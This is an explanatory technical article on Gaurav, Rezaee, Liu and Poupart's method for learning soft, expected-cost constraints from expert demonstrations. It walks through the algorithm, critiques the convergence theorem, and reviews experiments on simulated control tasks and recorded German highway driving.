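# Pascal Poupart and collaborators on learning soft constraints from expert demonstrations

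## Inferring an unstated rule from people who follow it

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover an unwritten rule from recordings of people or machines that already follow it. For example, a highway driver wants to arrive soon but keeps a gap to the car ahead. The goal of arriving soon is easy to write as a score that adds points for progress toward the destination and deducts points for standing still. The proper gap is harder to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can shrink in slow, dense traffic and has to grow in bad weather or at high speed. Few drivers could state the gap as a formula, but they keep it anyway, so recordings of their driving contain evidence about what it is.

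In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Ashish Gaurav, Kasra Rezaee, Guiliang Liu and Pascal Poupart proposed a way to infer such a rule when it holds on average but not on every occasion. Gaurav and Poupart are at the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute in Toronto, Rezaee is at Huawei Technologies Canada, and Liu is at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Poupart is a professor of computer science and has held a research chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, since 2018, according to CIFAR's *Pascal Poupart* page. Huawei Canada, the province of Ontario, the Canadian government and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors provided resources for the work at Waterloo.

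Poupart supervised Gaurav's doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*. In it, Gaurav (2025) reports having conceived the method, written the code and run the experiments, with feedback from Rezaee and Liu and editing help from Poupart. Gaurav and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 2 June 2022 and the final version on 27 April 2023. They presented it at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference held in Kigali from 1 to 5 May 2023. The organisers gave it an oral slot and the label "top 25% paper".

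### Two forward problems and their inverses

In reinforcement learning an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it is in some state s (its speed and the distance to the next car, say) and takes an action a (brake, accelerate). A reward function r(s, a) gives the score for each state and action. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, that says which action the agent takes in each state, and one run from start to end is a trajectory. Write J(π, r) for the total reward that a policy earns on average:

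J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy under this measure:

RL(r) = the policy π that maximises J(π, r)

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second account. (A Markov decision process is the formal model behind all this: states, actions, rewards, and the chances of moving from one state to the next.) Alongside the reward there is a constraint function c(s, a), which charges a cost for each state and action, and a threshold β, which limits the expected total cost:

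CRL(r, c, β) = the policy π that maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ β

Gaurav illustrates the difference with a delivery truck. Serving Company A pays 5, Company B pays 3 and Company C pays 1, and the drive to the last warehouse always costs 1. A truck that maximises reward alone goes to A, for a total of 4. But it would weigh 300 kg on the way to A, compared with 200 kg for B and 100 kg for C. Under a weight limit of 200 kg, the best choice is B, for a total of 2.

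Both problems start from a goal and end with behaviour. The inverse problems start from behaviour, in the form of expert demonstrations D: recorded trajectories of an agent who is presumably acting optimally. Let d measure how much two sets of trajectories differ. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward function that would make an agent behave like the expert:

IRL(D) = the reward function r that minimises d(D, trajectories of RL(r))

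Inverse constraint learning takes the reward function as given and looks for the missing constraint function:

ICL(r, D) = the constraint function c that minimises d(D, trajectories of CRL(r, c, β))

An observer who knew what the three companies pay but not about the weight limit would see trucks going to B day after day, passing up 2 units of income. Inverse constraint learning treats this choice, which would be a mistake if only the reward mattered, as evidence that going to A has a cost not reflected in the payments. Gaurav and colleagues search for that cost by alternately training a policy under the current guess at c and correcting the guess.

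### Three meanings of "no more than 3 units"

Gaurav and colleagues illustrate their definition of a soft constraint with an instruction to use no more than 3 units of energy. Suppose a vehicle makes three trips that use 1, 2 and 6 units, ignoring discounting. As a hard constraint, the instruction applies to every trip, so the 6-unit trip breaks it. As a soft constraint, it applies to the average, which is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3, so the vehicle complies. A probabilistic constraint requires at least a stated share of trips to stay within the limit. Two of the three trips do, which satisfies a required share of 60% but not 70%.

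The average for a set of trips doesn't determine the share within budget, or vice versa. Trips of 1, 4 and 4 units also average 3, but only one is within budget. Trips of 2, 2 and 50 units have the same share within budget as the original three, but they average 18. So under a soft constraint the size of a violation matters, and an agent can offset a large one by staying further under budget on other trips. Gaurav's thesis calls soft constraints "expected constraints", which is less likely to mislead.

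A soft constraint becomes a hard one when β = 0. Costs in this framework are never negative, so their average is zero only if every one of them is zero. J(π, c) ≤ 0 therefore holds only if every trajectory with a nonzero probability of occurring has a total cost of zero. The constraint function then forbids any state and action with a positive cost. In the energy example, setting β = 0 with the same costs would forbid using energy at all. To express the hard rule "never more than 3 units", one would have to assign a cost only to energy beyond the third unit and keep a running total in the state.

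Poupart and his collaborators use constraints that hold on average, even though most safety rules sound absolute, because an agent in a random environment can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. Another car can cut in and close the gap through no fault of the driver, and sensors can misread distances. A method that can only learn hard rules has to discard such recordings or settle for a weaker rule that they satisfy.

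### What the problem takes for granted

Poupart and collaborators assume that the reward function is known and learn only a single constraint, because different explanations can fit the same demonstrations equally well, a problem called unidentifiability. For example, a driver who hangs back may be obeying a rule about gaps or may just enjoy an easy drive, and the recording looks the same either way. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) mentions the extreme case for rewards, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits anything an expert might do. Learning the reward and the constraint together makes the problem worse, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

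Fixing the reward does not determine a unique constraint. Doubling every cost and β leaves exactly the same policies compliant, so Gaurav and colleagues choose β in advance and learn only c, which loses no generality as long as c can take any value. Gaurav's thesis describes a less obvious ambiguity, which comes from adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long trajectory the additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If β is lowered by the average of Φ(s₀), the same policies comply, even though the costs of individual steps may look quite different. When that average is zero, β does not change, so choosing β in advance does not remove this ambiguity. Liu and colleagues illustrate a simpler case, in which any of three different blocked regions would explain an expert's detour across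 a small grid. Gaurav's stated aim allows for such ambiguity, since it is to find *a* constraint that explains the demonstrations, which need not be the one the expert had in mind.

Gaurav also argues that learning only one constraint is not very restrictive, because a neural network can encode several conditions joined by "and" or "or". That seems right for conditions on individual states and actions, but it works less well for budgets. If a driver has one average limit on fuel and another on lateness, combining them into a single total would let fuel savings offset lateness.

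The expert also has to be good at the task. The method treats any reward the expert gives up as evidence of the hidden rule, so it needs demonstrations that are optimal or nearly so, and that stay within the budget on average. Gaurav and colleagues hypothesise that if the demonstrations are not optimal, the method would learn a different constraint, one under which the observed behaviour is optimal. If they are right, the method would infer a stricter rule from a driver who was slow only because of inattention.

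### Why a constraint and not a penalty

One could instead learn a reward function that already includes a penalty for driving too close. Gaurav and colleagues argue for constraints because they are often easier to interpret and can represent safety requirements more strictly. The first reason is weaker when the constraint is a neural network. Anyone can understand "3 units of energy", but people can interpret a network that assigns a cost to every state and action only when it has few enough inputs to plot.

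In the thesis Gaurav adds that a constraint is easier to reuse in a new environment. Liu and colleagues, who include Gaurav and Poupart, support this with an example in which two routes lead to the same goal. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The experts always take the longer route. This could be because the state is forbidden, or because it carries a penalty of a little over 1, say 1.5, which reduces the shorter route's reward to 8.5. Both explanations reproduce what the experts do. But in a new environment where the longer route earns only 8, an agent that has learned the penalty takes the shorter route through the state, while an agent that has learned the prohibition still avoids it.

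The argument is sound, but it uses a hard constraint. A soft constraint with a positive β would permit some trips through the avoided state in both environments, up to the budget. Later research has raised further doubts about how well learned constraints transfer.

### The field before 2023

Researchers had been inferring constraints from demonstrations for several years. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assumed that an expert who passes up a lower-cost path must have a reason. Given safe demonstrations, they generated lower-cost trajectories, treated these as unsafe, and solved for an unsafe region consistent with both sets.

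Scobee and Sastry recast the problem in terms of likelihood, for environments with finitely many states and actions and a known reward. In their model, an expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They then look for the prohibition that rules out as much of this probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration. The constraints are hard, and the method cannot learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement for clean data in future work.

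Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to continuous states and actions by training a neural network to predict which state-action pairs the rule allows. Later papers usually cite this work as Malik et al. (2021), after its conference publication, and Gaurav and colleagues used it as a baseline. The work comes close to covering soft constraints. Anwar and colleagues note that a budget above zero defines a soft constraint, and they train their agent with a very small positive budget because no policy would satisfy the learned constraint with a budget of exactly zero. But they limit the problem to hard constraints, which they consider a minor loss because safety rules and physical limits are often hard.

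The phrase "soft constraints" was already in use with another meaning. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) learned penalties for states, actions and features of a small grid world and subtracted them from the reward. In a follow-up, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), they added a way to convert each penalty into a probability that the state, action or feature is constrained. Gaurav and colleagues class the 2021 work as learning probabilistic constraints, because a penalty makes a trajectory less likely without making it impossible. Glazier and colleagues do not infer costs whose average total must stay within a limit in either paper.

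Gaurav and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first method to learn cumulative soft constraints, which limit the expected total cost of a trajectory, as in a constrained Markov decision process. They also write that it works in both discrete and continuous settings. The claim to be first is fairly narrow, since the literature already included penalties called soft constraints and constraints represented by neural networks. They claim as new the inference of a cost function that goes with a budget an expert meets only on average.

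## How the method finds a constraint, and what its proof guarantees

The method alternates between training a policy and correcting a guess about the constraint. This approach comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the guess is about the reward. Gaurav and colleagues first describe an idealised procedure and prove that it ends with the expert's behaviour. They then describe an approximation that a computer can run.

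### The two steps

The idealised procedure collects policies in a set Π, which starts empty. Write π_E for the expert's policy. Each round consists of two steps:

Policy step: π* = the policy π that maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ β. Add π* to Π.

The constraint step sets c* to the constraint function c that maximises the smallest J(π, c) among the policies π in Π, subject to J(π_E, c) ≤ β.

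The policy step uses ordinary constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest reward that the current costs allow. If this policy gets more reward than the expert, the current costs must be missing a constraint that the expert follows, because the expert could have done the same and didn't. The constraint step then raises costs until even the lowest-cost policy in Π is over the threshold, if possible. The condition on the expert stops this step from raising costs everywhere, so they build up where the earlier policies go and the expert doesn't.

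A small example, which is not from the paper, illustrates both steps. A short route earns a reward of 10 but crosses a forbidden cell. A long route earns 6 and avoids the cell, and the expert takes it. The threshold β is 1, and the agent must choose one route without randomising. Each route's cost is capped at 5 because the constraint step would have no maximum if costs were unbounded. All costs start at zero.

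- **Round 1.** With no costs, the best policy is the short route, so Π = {short}. The constraint step raises the cost of the short route to 5 while keeping the long route at 1 or below. It may put this cost on the forbidden cell or on any other cell that only the short route crosses.
- **Round 2.** The short route is now over the threshold, so the best remaining policy is the long route, and Π = {short, long}. The constraint step would have to push both routes above 1, but the long route is the expert's and cannot go above 1. Π stops growing, and the last policy added is the expert's.

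The costs from round 1 are the ones worth keeping. The constraint step in round 2 has many solutions, and one of them assigns a cost of exactly 1 to each route, which would permit the short route again.

Randomising between the routes would make the example harder. If the long route had a cost of 0 after round 1, an agent could take the short route on one trip in five, for an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 6.8. The next constraint step would then raise the cost of the long route to 1, leaving no budget for the short one.

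### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in the paper states that the last policy added to Π generates the same trajectories as the expert. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns the same expected reward as the expert's.

The proof is by contradiction. Let V be the lowest cost of any policy in Π after the constraint step. Because there are finitely many policies, Π must eventually stop growing. Let π* and c* be the policy and the constraint function at that point. The policy step only considers policies within the threshold β, so J(π*, c*) ≤ β. Since π* is in Π, it follows that V ≤ β.

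Now suppose that π* is not the expert's policy. The constraint step always keeps the expert within the threshold, so the expert's policy was available in every round, and the policy step never chose it. Every policy in Π must therefore earn at least as much as the expert, and by the third assumption it must earn strictly more. Gaurav and colleagues then pick a cost proportional to the reward:

ĉ(s, a) = β · r(s, a) / J(π_E, r)

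Under ĉ, the expert's expected cost is exactly β, so the constraint step may choose ĉ. Every policy π in Π has an expected cost of β · J(π, r) / J(π_E, r), which is more than β because π has a higher expected reward than the expert. By choosing ĉ, the constraint step can raise the expected cost of every policy in Π above β, so V > β. This contradicts V ≤ β, so π* must be the expert's policy.

Gaurav and colleagues argue that the first two assumptions are mild. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can make any reward non-negative, and they say this does not change which policies are better. That is true if all trajectories last equally long, but if an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, the constant rewards the agent for taking longer to get there. They also argue that the number of policies is finite because a computer stores a policy's parameters with finite precision. But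 a network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible settings, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of rounds.

The proof also requires β to be greater than zero, a condition the paper does not list. If β = 0, ĉ is zero everywhere and rules out nothing, so the proof does not cover hard constraints expressed as β = 0.

Gaurav's thesis omits the third assumption from its version of the theorem. The proof there refers to three assumptions but lists only two, and it still relies on the missing one. It moves from π* and the expert being different policies to their earning different rewards, but different policies can earn the same reward.

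The theorem can fail without this assumption. Suppose that two routes both earn a reward of 6 and that the expert chooses between them with equal probability. The procedure may find the first route, raise its cost above β, and then find the second. The expert's average cost is the average of the two routes' costs, so no constraint function can put both routes above β while keeping the expert at or below it. Depending on how ties are broken, the procedure may then stop with a policy that always takes the second route. This policy earns the same reward as the expert but does not generate the same trajectories. The 2023 statement of the theorem is more reliable because it includes all three assumptions.

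### Matching behaviour is not the same as finding the rule

The cost ĉ also shows that the theorem guarantees little about the true rule. In the two-route example, ĉ = r/6, so the long route costs 1 and the short one costs about 1.67. An agent that respects ĉ behaves exactly like the expert, but the constraint only caps the agent's reward at 6 and doesn't identify the forbidden cell.

The difference would appear in a new task, where ĉ would forbid a harmless route worth 12 because its cost under ĉ would be 2. It would allow a route worth 5 that runs through the forbidden cell, because that route's cost would be 0.83.

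The procedure need not return ĉ. In round 1 of the example, it would select costs that assign 5 to the short route. But ĉ reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly, and the theorem guarantees only that the result matches the expert. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method may not recover the true constraint function, and they rely on experiments to show that it often comes close.

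### From the theorem to a working algorithm

Gaurav and colleagues cannot run the idealised procedure as it stands. They have recordings of the expert but not the expert's policy, Π can become very large, and maximising a minimum over many policies is difficult. So they estimate the expert's cost from the recordings and replace the cheapest policy in Π with a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far, π_mix:

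c* = the constraint function c that maximises J(π_mix, c) subject to J(π_E, c) ≤ β

They point out that this change gives up the guarantee, because the average cost can be high even when one policy's cost is low. If two past policies have costs of 9 and 0.5, their average is 4.75, but with β = 1 the second is still allowed. They argue that raising the average usually raises the cost of every policy in the mixture, and they report that the algorithm still converges in their experiments.

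The constraint function is a neural network, and its training has to respect the limit on the expert's cost. For this Gaurav and colleagues use the penalty method, which replaces a strict condition with a charge for breaking it. The network minimises

L(c) = −J(π_mix, c) + λ · ReLU(J(π_E, c) − β)

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. While the expert is within budget, the second term is zero and training only raises the mixture's cost. Once the expert exceeds the budget, each extra unit of expert cost adds λ to the loss. Gaurav and colleagues tried λ = 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 too weak, and settled on 15. The expert can still exceed the budget with λ = 15, because raising the cost of a state that the mixture visits more than 15 times as often as the expert reduces the loss even when the expert is over budget.

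They treat the policy step differently, first adjusting the policy until its estimated cost is within β. They then improve its reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty term, and repeat both updates many times. Gaurav explains in the thesis that a sizeable penalty during the reward update left the policy stuck in regions that satisfied the constraint but earned little. The method does not guarantee that the policy stays within budget after each reward update, but in their experiments it approximately did.

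As the agent comes to behave more like the expert, the two terms of the loss increasingly conflict over the same states, one raising their cost and the other lowering it. To reduce this conflict, Gaurav and colleagues train a density model on the expert's recordings before the first round. The model, a kind of neural network called a normalizing flow, estimates how probable each state-action pair is in the expert's data. They take the negative logarithm of this probability, which is large for rare pairs, and count a pair as unlike the expert if the value is more than one standard deviation above the expert's mean.

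The weight of a trajectory is the share of its pairs that are unlike the expert's. If 10 of 50 pairs are unlike the expert's, the weight is 0.2. Gaurav and colleagues take more trajectories for the mixture from policies with a higher average weight, and then count each trajectory in the mixture in proportion to its own weight. A trajectory that looks entirely like the expert's has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the first term of the loss.

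The algorithm stops when the latest policy visits states and actions about as often as the expert does, as measured by the normalized accrual dissimilarity (NAD), or after a set number of rounds (10 for the simplest tasks and 3 for the highway task). The NAD test compares only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the true rule from a cost like ĉ. The published pseudocode adjusts the constraint function once more before applying the test, so it returns a function one step newer than the one used to train the last policy.

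### Which parts matter

Gaurav and colleagues tested several of these choices by removing or replacing them. In one test, on a 7 × 7 grid world, they replaced the fixed penalty in the constraint step with the usual alternative, the Lagrangian method. This method changes λ during training, raising it while the expert is over budget and lowering it while the expert is within budget. The value of λ oscillated. At first most expert demonstrations satisfied the learned constraint, but the share fell as training went on, which did not happen with the fixed penalty. The Lagrangian version still found a noisy but reasonable constraint, so the fixed penalty's advantage is stability. For the policy step, they used existing Lagrangian code to save time on the robot and lane-change tasks.

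They also compared the full algorithm with two simpler versions on two grid worlds and two tasks of balancing a pole on a cart. One version used only the latest policy in the constraint step, with no mixture or weights. It performed worse on the first grid world, where it tended to diverge or cycle. One would expect this, because once the agent has left the short route, nothing keeps the constraint on that route in place. The other version kept the mixture but weighted all policies and trajectories equally. It converged more slowly on the second grid world and one of the pole tasks. On the other pole task, all three versions did about equally well. Gaurav and colleagues call the improvement from reweighting minor, and keeping old policies in the mixture seems to matter more.

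### The cost of choosing β in advance

Choosing β in advance is harmless only if the constraint network can rescale its costs to fit. The network cannot always do this, because its last layer is a sigmoid, which limits every output to between 0 and 1. Gaurav and colleagues chose the sigmoid so that people can read 0 as safe and 1 as unsafe.

Suppose one visit to a forbidden cell has a cost of 1 and β is 0.99. Expressing the same rule with β = 5.99 would require a cost of about 6.05, which is beyond the network's range. The network can keep the agent out of the cell only by also assigning costs to other cells along the way. Gaurav and colleagues trained on both grid worlds with thresholds of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99, and their results fit this explanation. Higher thresholds produced more high-cost cells and a larger error relative to the true constraint.

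Poupart and his collaborators set the threshold β to 0.99 for the grid worlds to rule out every cell with a cost of 1. This works for an agent that always takes the same route, but the limit applies to the average cost, so an agent that crosses one such cell on 99 trips out of 100 still complies. For the pole, robot and lane-change tasks, they picked β by trying two values. The threshold is therefore partly a tuning choice, and the learned costs are hard to interpret without it.

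### Rules about a share of trajectories

In his thesis Gaurav extends the method to probabilistic constraints, with δ as the share of trajectories that must stay within β. His first approach reuses the existing algorithm with a lower threshold:

if J(π, c) ≤ β(1 − δ), then at least a share δ of trajectories cost β or less

If β = 10 and δ = 0.9, the average cost may be at most 10 × 0.1 = 1. If more than a tenth of trips had a cost above 10, those trips alone would bring the average above 1. So at least nine trips in ten must have a cost of 10 or less. This argument assumes that costs are never negative.

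Meeting the lower threshold is sufficient but far from necessary. An agent whose trips all cost 9 never exceeds 10, yet its average is nine times the lower threshold. As δ approaches 1, the lower threshold approaches zero, which brings back the problem that hard constraints have in random environments.

Gaurav demonstrates this with a grid world in which the forbidden region overlaps the starting region, so some trips break the rule before the agent moves. With β = 0.99 and δ = 0.6, the lower threshold is 0.396. If more than 39.6% of trips start on a cell that costs 1, the expert's average is already too high under the true costs. The constraint step then has to lower the cost of forbidden cells, and the algorithm had difficulty recovering the constraint.

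Gaurav's second approach, inverse probabilistic constraint learning, works with the share directly. The policy step maximises reward while keeping at least a share δ of the agent's trajectories within β. The constraint step maximises the share of the mixture's trajectories that exceed β, while keeping at least a share δ of the expert's trajectories within it. Because a trajectory is either within the limit or not, a small change in costs usually leaves the share unchanged, so training can't tell which way to adjust them. Gaurav therefore replaces the jump at β with a smooth curve. The mixture, the density model and the penalty are the same as in the original algorithm.

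The thesis also includes a convergence theorem for this approach, but its proof does not hold as written. The proof relies on a constraint function that assigns the same value to every step, set so that every trajectory's total is slightly above β. The expert's trajectories would exceed β too, so the constraint step could never choose this function. The expert who tosses a coin between two equally good routes is a counterexample here too, because with δ = 0.9 both routes must stay within β, and the procedure can stop at whichever it finds first.

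Gaurav compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The constraint error is the average squared gap between the learned and true constraint functions.

| Task | Required share δ | Share within β, lower threshold | Share within β, direct method | Constraint error, lower threshold | Constraint error, direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
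| Pole on a cart | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ant robot | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah robot | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The lower threshold made agents more cautious than the rule required, as the arithmetic suggests, while the direct method stayed closer to the required share. The direct method's policies were also closer to the expert's on all four tasks. Its constraint error was lower on three of them, although the difference on the grid world is tiny.

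Two details weaken the comparison. On the pole and robot tasks, the two approaches used different algorithms for the policy step, which may explain some of the difference in behaviour. On the Ant task, the direct method's share was 0.72 with a spread of 0.32 across runs, so at least one run must have fallen short of 0.7, even though Gaurav writes that the final policies always satisfy the probabilistic constraint.

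## Tests in simulated control and on recorded highway driving

Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks, with five training runs per task. In six tasks they wrote the hidden rule themselves, so they could compare the learned costs with the true ones. The other two use recordings of human drivers, and nobody knows what rule the drivers were following.

### Six tasks with a known answer

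Two of the tasks are 7 × 7 grid worlds in which an agent can move in eight directions and has to go around forbidden cells to reach a goal. Two others require balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. In one, Move Right, the cart has to stay at position 0.2 or further right. In the other, Mid, the cart must not move right when it is at position 1 or further right, or move left when it is at −1 or further left. The last two tasks use simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, which must not back up past position −1. Malik et al. had set this limit at −3, and Gaurav and colleagues moved it closer to make the tasks harder.

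Poupart and his collaborators recorded demonstrations from agents they had trained under the true constraint, making sure that the average cost stayed within the β for that task. This test favours the method because the experts follow exactly the kind of rule it can express, which a human expert may not.

One baseline is Malik et al.'s hard-constraint method. The other, GAIL-Constraint, adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to fool it. Here the agent maximises

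r(s, a) + log(1 − c(s, a))

The second term is zero where c = 0 and falls without limit as c approaches 1, so the constraint works as a penalty on the reward.

### Two scores and their blind spots

The constraint mean squared error (CMSE) compares the learned costs with the true ones at evenly spaced points. It gives equal weight to all points, including those no sensible agent would visit, and it penalises a constraint that differs from the true one even if both lead to the same behaviour. Gaurav points out that two equivalent constraints can have an arbitrarily large CMSE between them if one is a rescaled version of the other.

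The normalized accrual dissimilarity (NAD) compares how often the agent and the expert visit each point. It converts the visit counts into shares and measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. The constraint-learning algorithm also uses NAD to decide when to stop. NAD does not distinguish between constraints that produce the same behaviour. It also depends on the algorithm that trains the final policy, so a good constraint can get a bad NAD if that algorithm does poorly.

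The table gives the average scores over five runs. Lower is better for both.

| Task | CMSE, soft-constraint method | CMSE, GAIL-Constraint | CMSE, Malik et al. | NAD, soft-constraint method | NAD, GAIL-Constraint | NAD, Malik et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Grid world B | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Pole, Move Right | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 1.80 | 12.32 |
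| Pole, Mid | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 3.04 | 7.23 | 13.21 |
| Ant | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 6.84 | 8.02 | 9.50 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 10.16 | 14.38 | 7.50 |

The soft-constraint method has the lowest constraint error on all six tasks. On the four simpler ones its error is 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for the baselines. A constraint function that is zero everywhere, which amounts to finding no rule, would have an error of about 0.53 on Move Right, 0.31 on Mid and 0.40 on the two robot tasks, measured on the points used for scoring. Malik et al.'s method did no better than this on the Ant task, and neither baseline did much better on Mid.

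When Gaurav and colleagues trained the same network directly on the true costs, its error rounded to 0.00 on every task, so the size of the network doesn't explain the soft-constraint method's remaining error.

The method has a smaller advantage in matching the expert's behaviour. On grid world B its NAD is 1.26, with a standard deviation of 0.62 across runs, and GAIL-Constraint's is 1.29. The gaps on Move Right and Ant are also within the spread across runs. The method is clearly ahead only on grid world A. GAIL-Constraint often imitates the expert about as well while getting the costs wrong, as one would expect if many constraints can explain the same behaviour.

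On HalfCheetah, Malik et al.'s method had the better NAD, 7.50 against 10.16 for Gaurav and colleagues' method. The standard deviations are 4.97 and 7.49, so five runs are too few to tell which method is better. Gaurav and colleagues found that the agent trained with Malik et al.'s method spent less time near the start and more time further forward. They suggest that a better algorithm for the policy step would close the gap, since their learned constraint is more accurate. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Gaurav also writes in the thesis that longer training would produce experts and agents that go further forward. This means the robot experts were probably not optimal, although the method assumes they are close to it.

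### How fair the comparison is

Gaurav and colleagues mostly used Malik et al.'s original settings for that baseline and were surprised by how poorly it did. They say it may need more tuning for each task and note that Malik et al. had demonstrated it only on simple rules with a single condition. The large gaps in the table may therefore be partly due to too little tuning of the baseline.

They did tune their own method somewhat, choosing β from 30 and 50 for the pole tasks and from 5 and 15 for the robots. If they used CMSE to make this choice, they relied on the true constraint, which is unavailable in any real application. The thesis repeats the 2023 scores and lists the original thresholds in its appendix, but its main text lists different ones (20 for both pole tasks and 15 for both robots). Anyone reproducing the results should start from the original values and the code that Gaurav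 and colleagues have published.

The thresholds also determine how much rule-breaking each task allows. The cart may start in a forbidden position, so the pole tasks need a generous budget. With a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold of 50 on Move Right lets the cart spend about the first 69 of its 200 steps in the forbidden region on every trip. On the grid worlds, an average limit of 0.99 still allows a forbidden crossing on most trips, so an expert that is optimal under the soft constraint would usually take a shortcut through one forbidden cell if that increased its reward. The low error on the grid worlds shows that the method can locate forbidden cells, but it is weaker evidence that the method can recover a budget that experts actually use.

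### Slippery floors and training time

Soft constraints are supposed to help most in random environments, so Gaurav and colleagues also made grid world A slippery, meaning the agent sometimes moves in a random direction instead of the intended one. The constraint error was 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08 at slip probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 0.08 without slipping. They say this is because a little slipping takes the agent to more states, so the method learns to avoid more of them, while a lot of slipping makes the demonstrations too noisy.

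Behaviour got steadily worse, with the NAD rising from 0.36 without slipping to 0.45, 1.13 and 1.29 in the slippery versions. Poupart and his collaborators report no baseline scores for those versions. The experiment shows that the method tolerates randomness, but not that it copes with randomness better than a method that learns hard constraints.

Poupart and his collaborators expected their method to be slower than the baselines because each round trains a new policy from scratch, but the times were comparable overall. On grid world A, their method took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 7 hours 15 minutes for GAIL-Constraint and 10 hours 43 minutes for Malik et al.'s method. On HalfCheetah, it took 9 hours 32 minutes, compared with 2 hours 32 minutes for GAIL-Constraint and 7 hours 28 minutes for Malik et al.'s method. Differences in code and machine load also affected these times. The method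 needs many more steps of interaction with the environment than either baseline, which would matter more if each step were run on a real robot.

### Following distance on the highway

HighD is a dataset of vehicle trajectories recorded by drone above German highways. Gaurav and colleagues took about 100 trajectories of at most 1,000 steps each from one scenario and used them to build a simulator. The simulated car starts at one end of a straight road and has to reach the other end without a collision, controlling only its acceleration. It observes 14 features, but the constraint network receives only two, the car's speed and the distance from its centre to the centre of the car ahead.

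At 20 m/s (72 km/h), all three methods learned a minimum gap of roughly 60 to 80 m, or 3 to 4 seconds of driving. Near 40 m/s (144 km/h), the soft-constraint method learned a gap of 125 to 150 m, while the two baselines learned 160 to 180 m. Only the baselines assigned high costs to some very large gaps, which makes no sense as a safety rule. Fewer of the drivers' recorded states fell in the soft-constraint method's high-cost region than in those of the baselines.

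The learned rule still forbids some recorded states, even though the threshold of 0.1 is tight. A single full-cost step at the start of one trip in ten would reach it. Discounting may partly explain this, since a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same cost at the start. The rule can therefore forbid what drivers do late in a trip with almost no effect on the total cost.

Nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so CMSE cannot be calculated for this task. The result is plausible, since any driver would expect the gap to grow with speed. But all three methods found this pattern, including the two that did much worse on the tasks with a known constraint, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. Some of the recorded gaps may also reflect an open road rather than a rule about distance. In the thesis, Gaurav also writes that the learned policy's behaviour on HighD is "not too close to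 the expert".

Gaurav also applied the later method for probabilistic constraints to HighD. The learned high-cost region did not overlap the drivers' recorded states when at least 90% of trajectories had to comply, but it did when the required share was 50%.

### Lane changes without traffic

The second driving task uses ExiD, another set of recordings from German highways. Gaurav and colleagues selected about 1,000 lane changes from five scenarios, choosing only those with no other vehicles around the car. The agent directly controls its sideways speed, and the constraint network receives this speed and the signed distance to the centre of the target lane.

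The learned rule in effect requires a car to move toward the lane it is changing into. At 10 m from the target lane, the car must approach at 1 m/s or more. At 2.5 m, the rule allows any sideways speed in the tested range, including a small correction away from the lane. GAIL-Constraint learned an imprecise rule that forbade much of what the drivers did, and Malik et al.'s method did not find a reasonable constraint.

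The result favours the soft-constraint method over the baselines, but the rule is not very informative, because an agent trying to reach the target lane has little reason to move away from it. Gaurav and colleagues excluded cases that require finding room between other cars, which is the hard part of changing lanes. As with HighD, there is no true constraint to compare with.

Gaurav's thesis describes the experiment differently, with three inputs added to the constraint's original two: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance to the vehicle behind, and whether there is any sideways overlap. Gaurav presents this as evidence that the method can learn a rule that changes with traffic from one moment to the next. But the same chapter describes the selected recordings as having no vehicles around the car, and an appendix still lists only two inputs. The plot of the learned rule holds the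 three traffic inputs fixed, so it can't show how the rule responds to traffic.

### Choosing what the constraint can depend on

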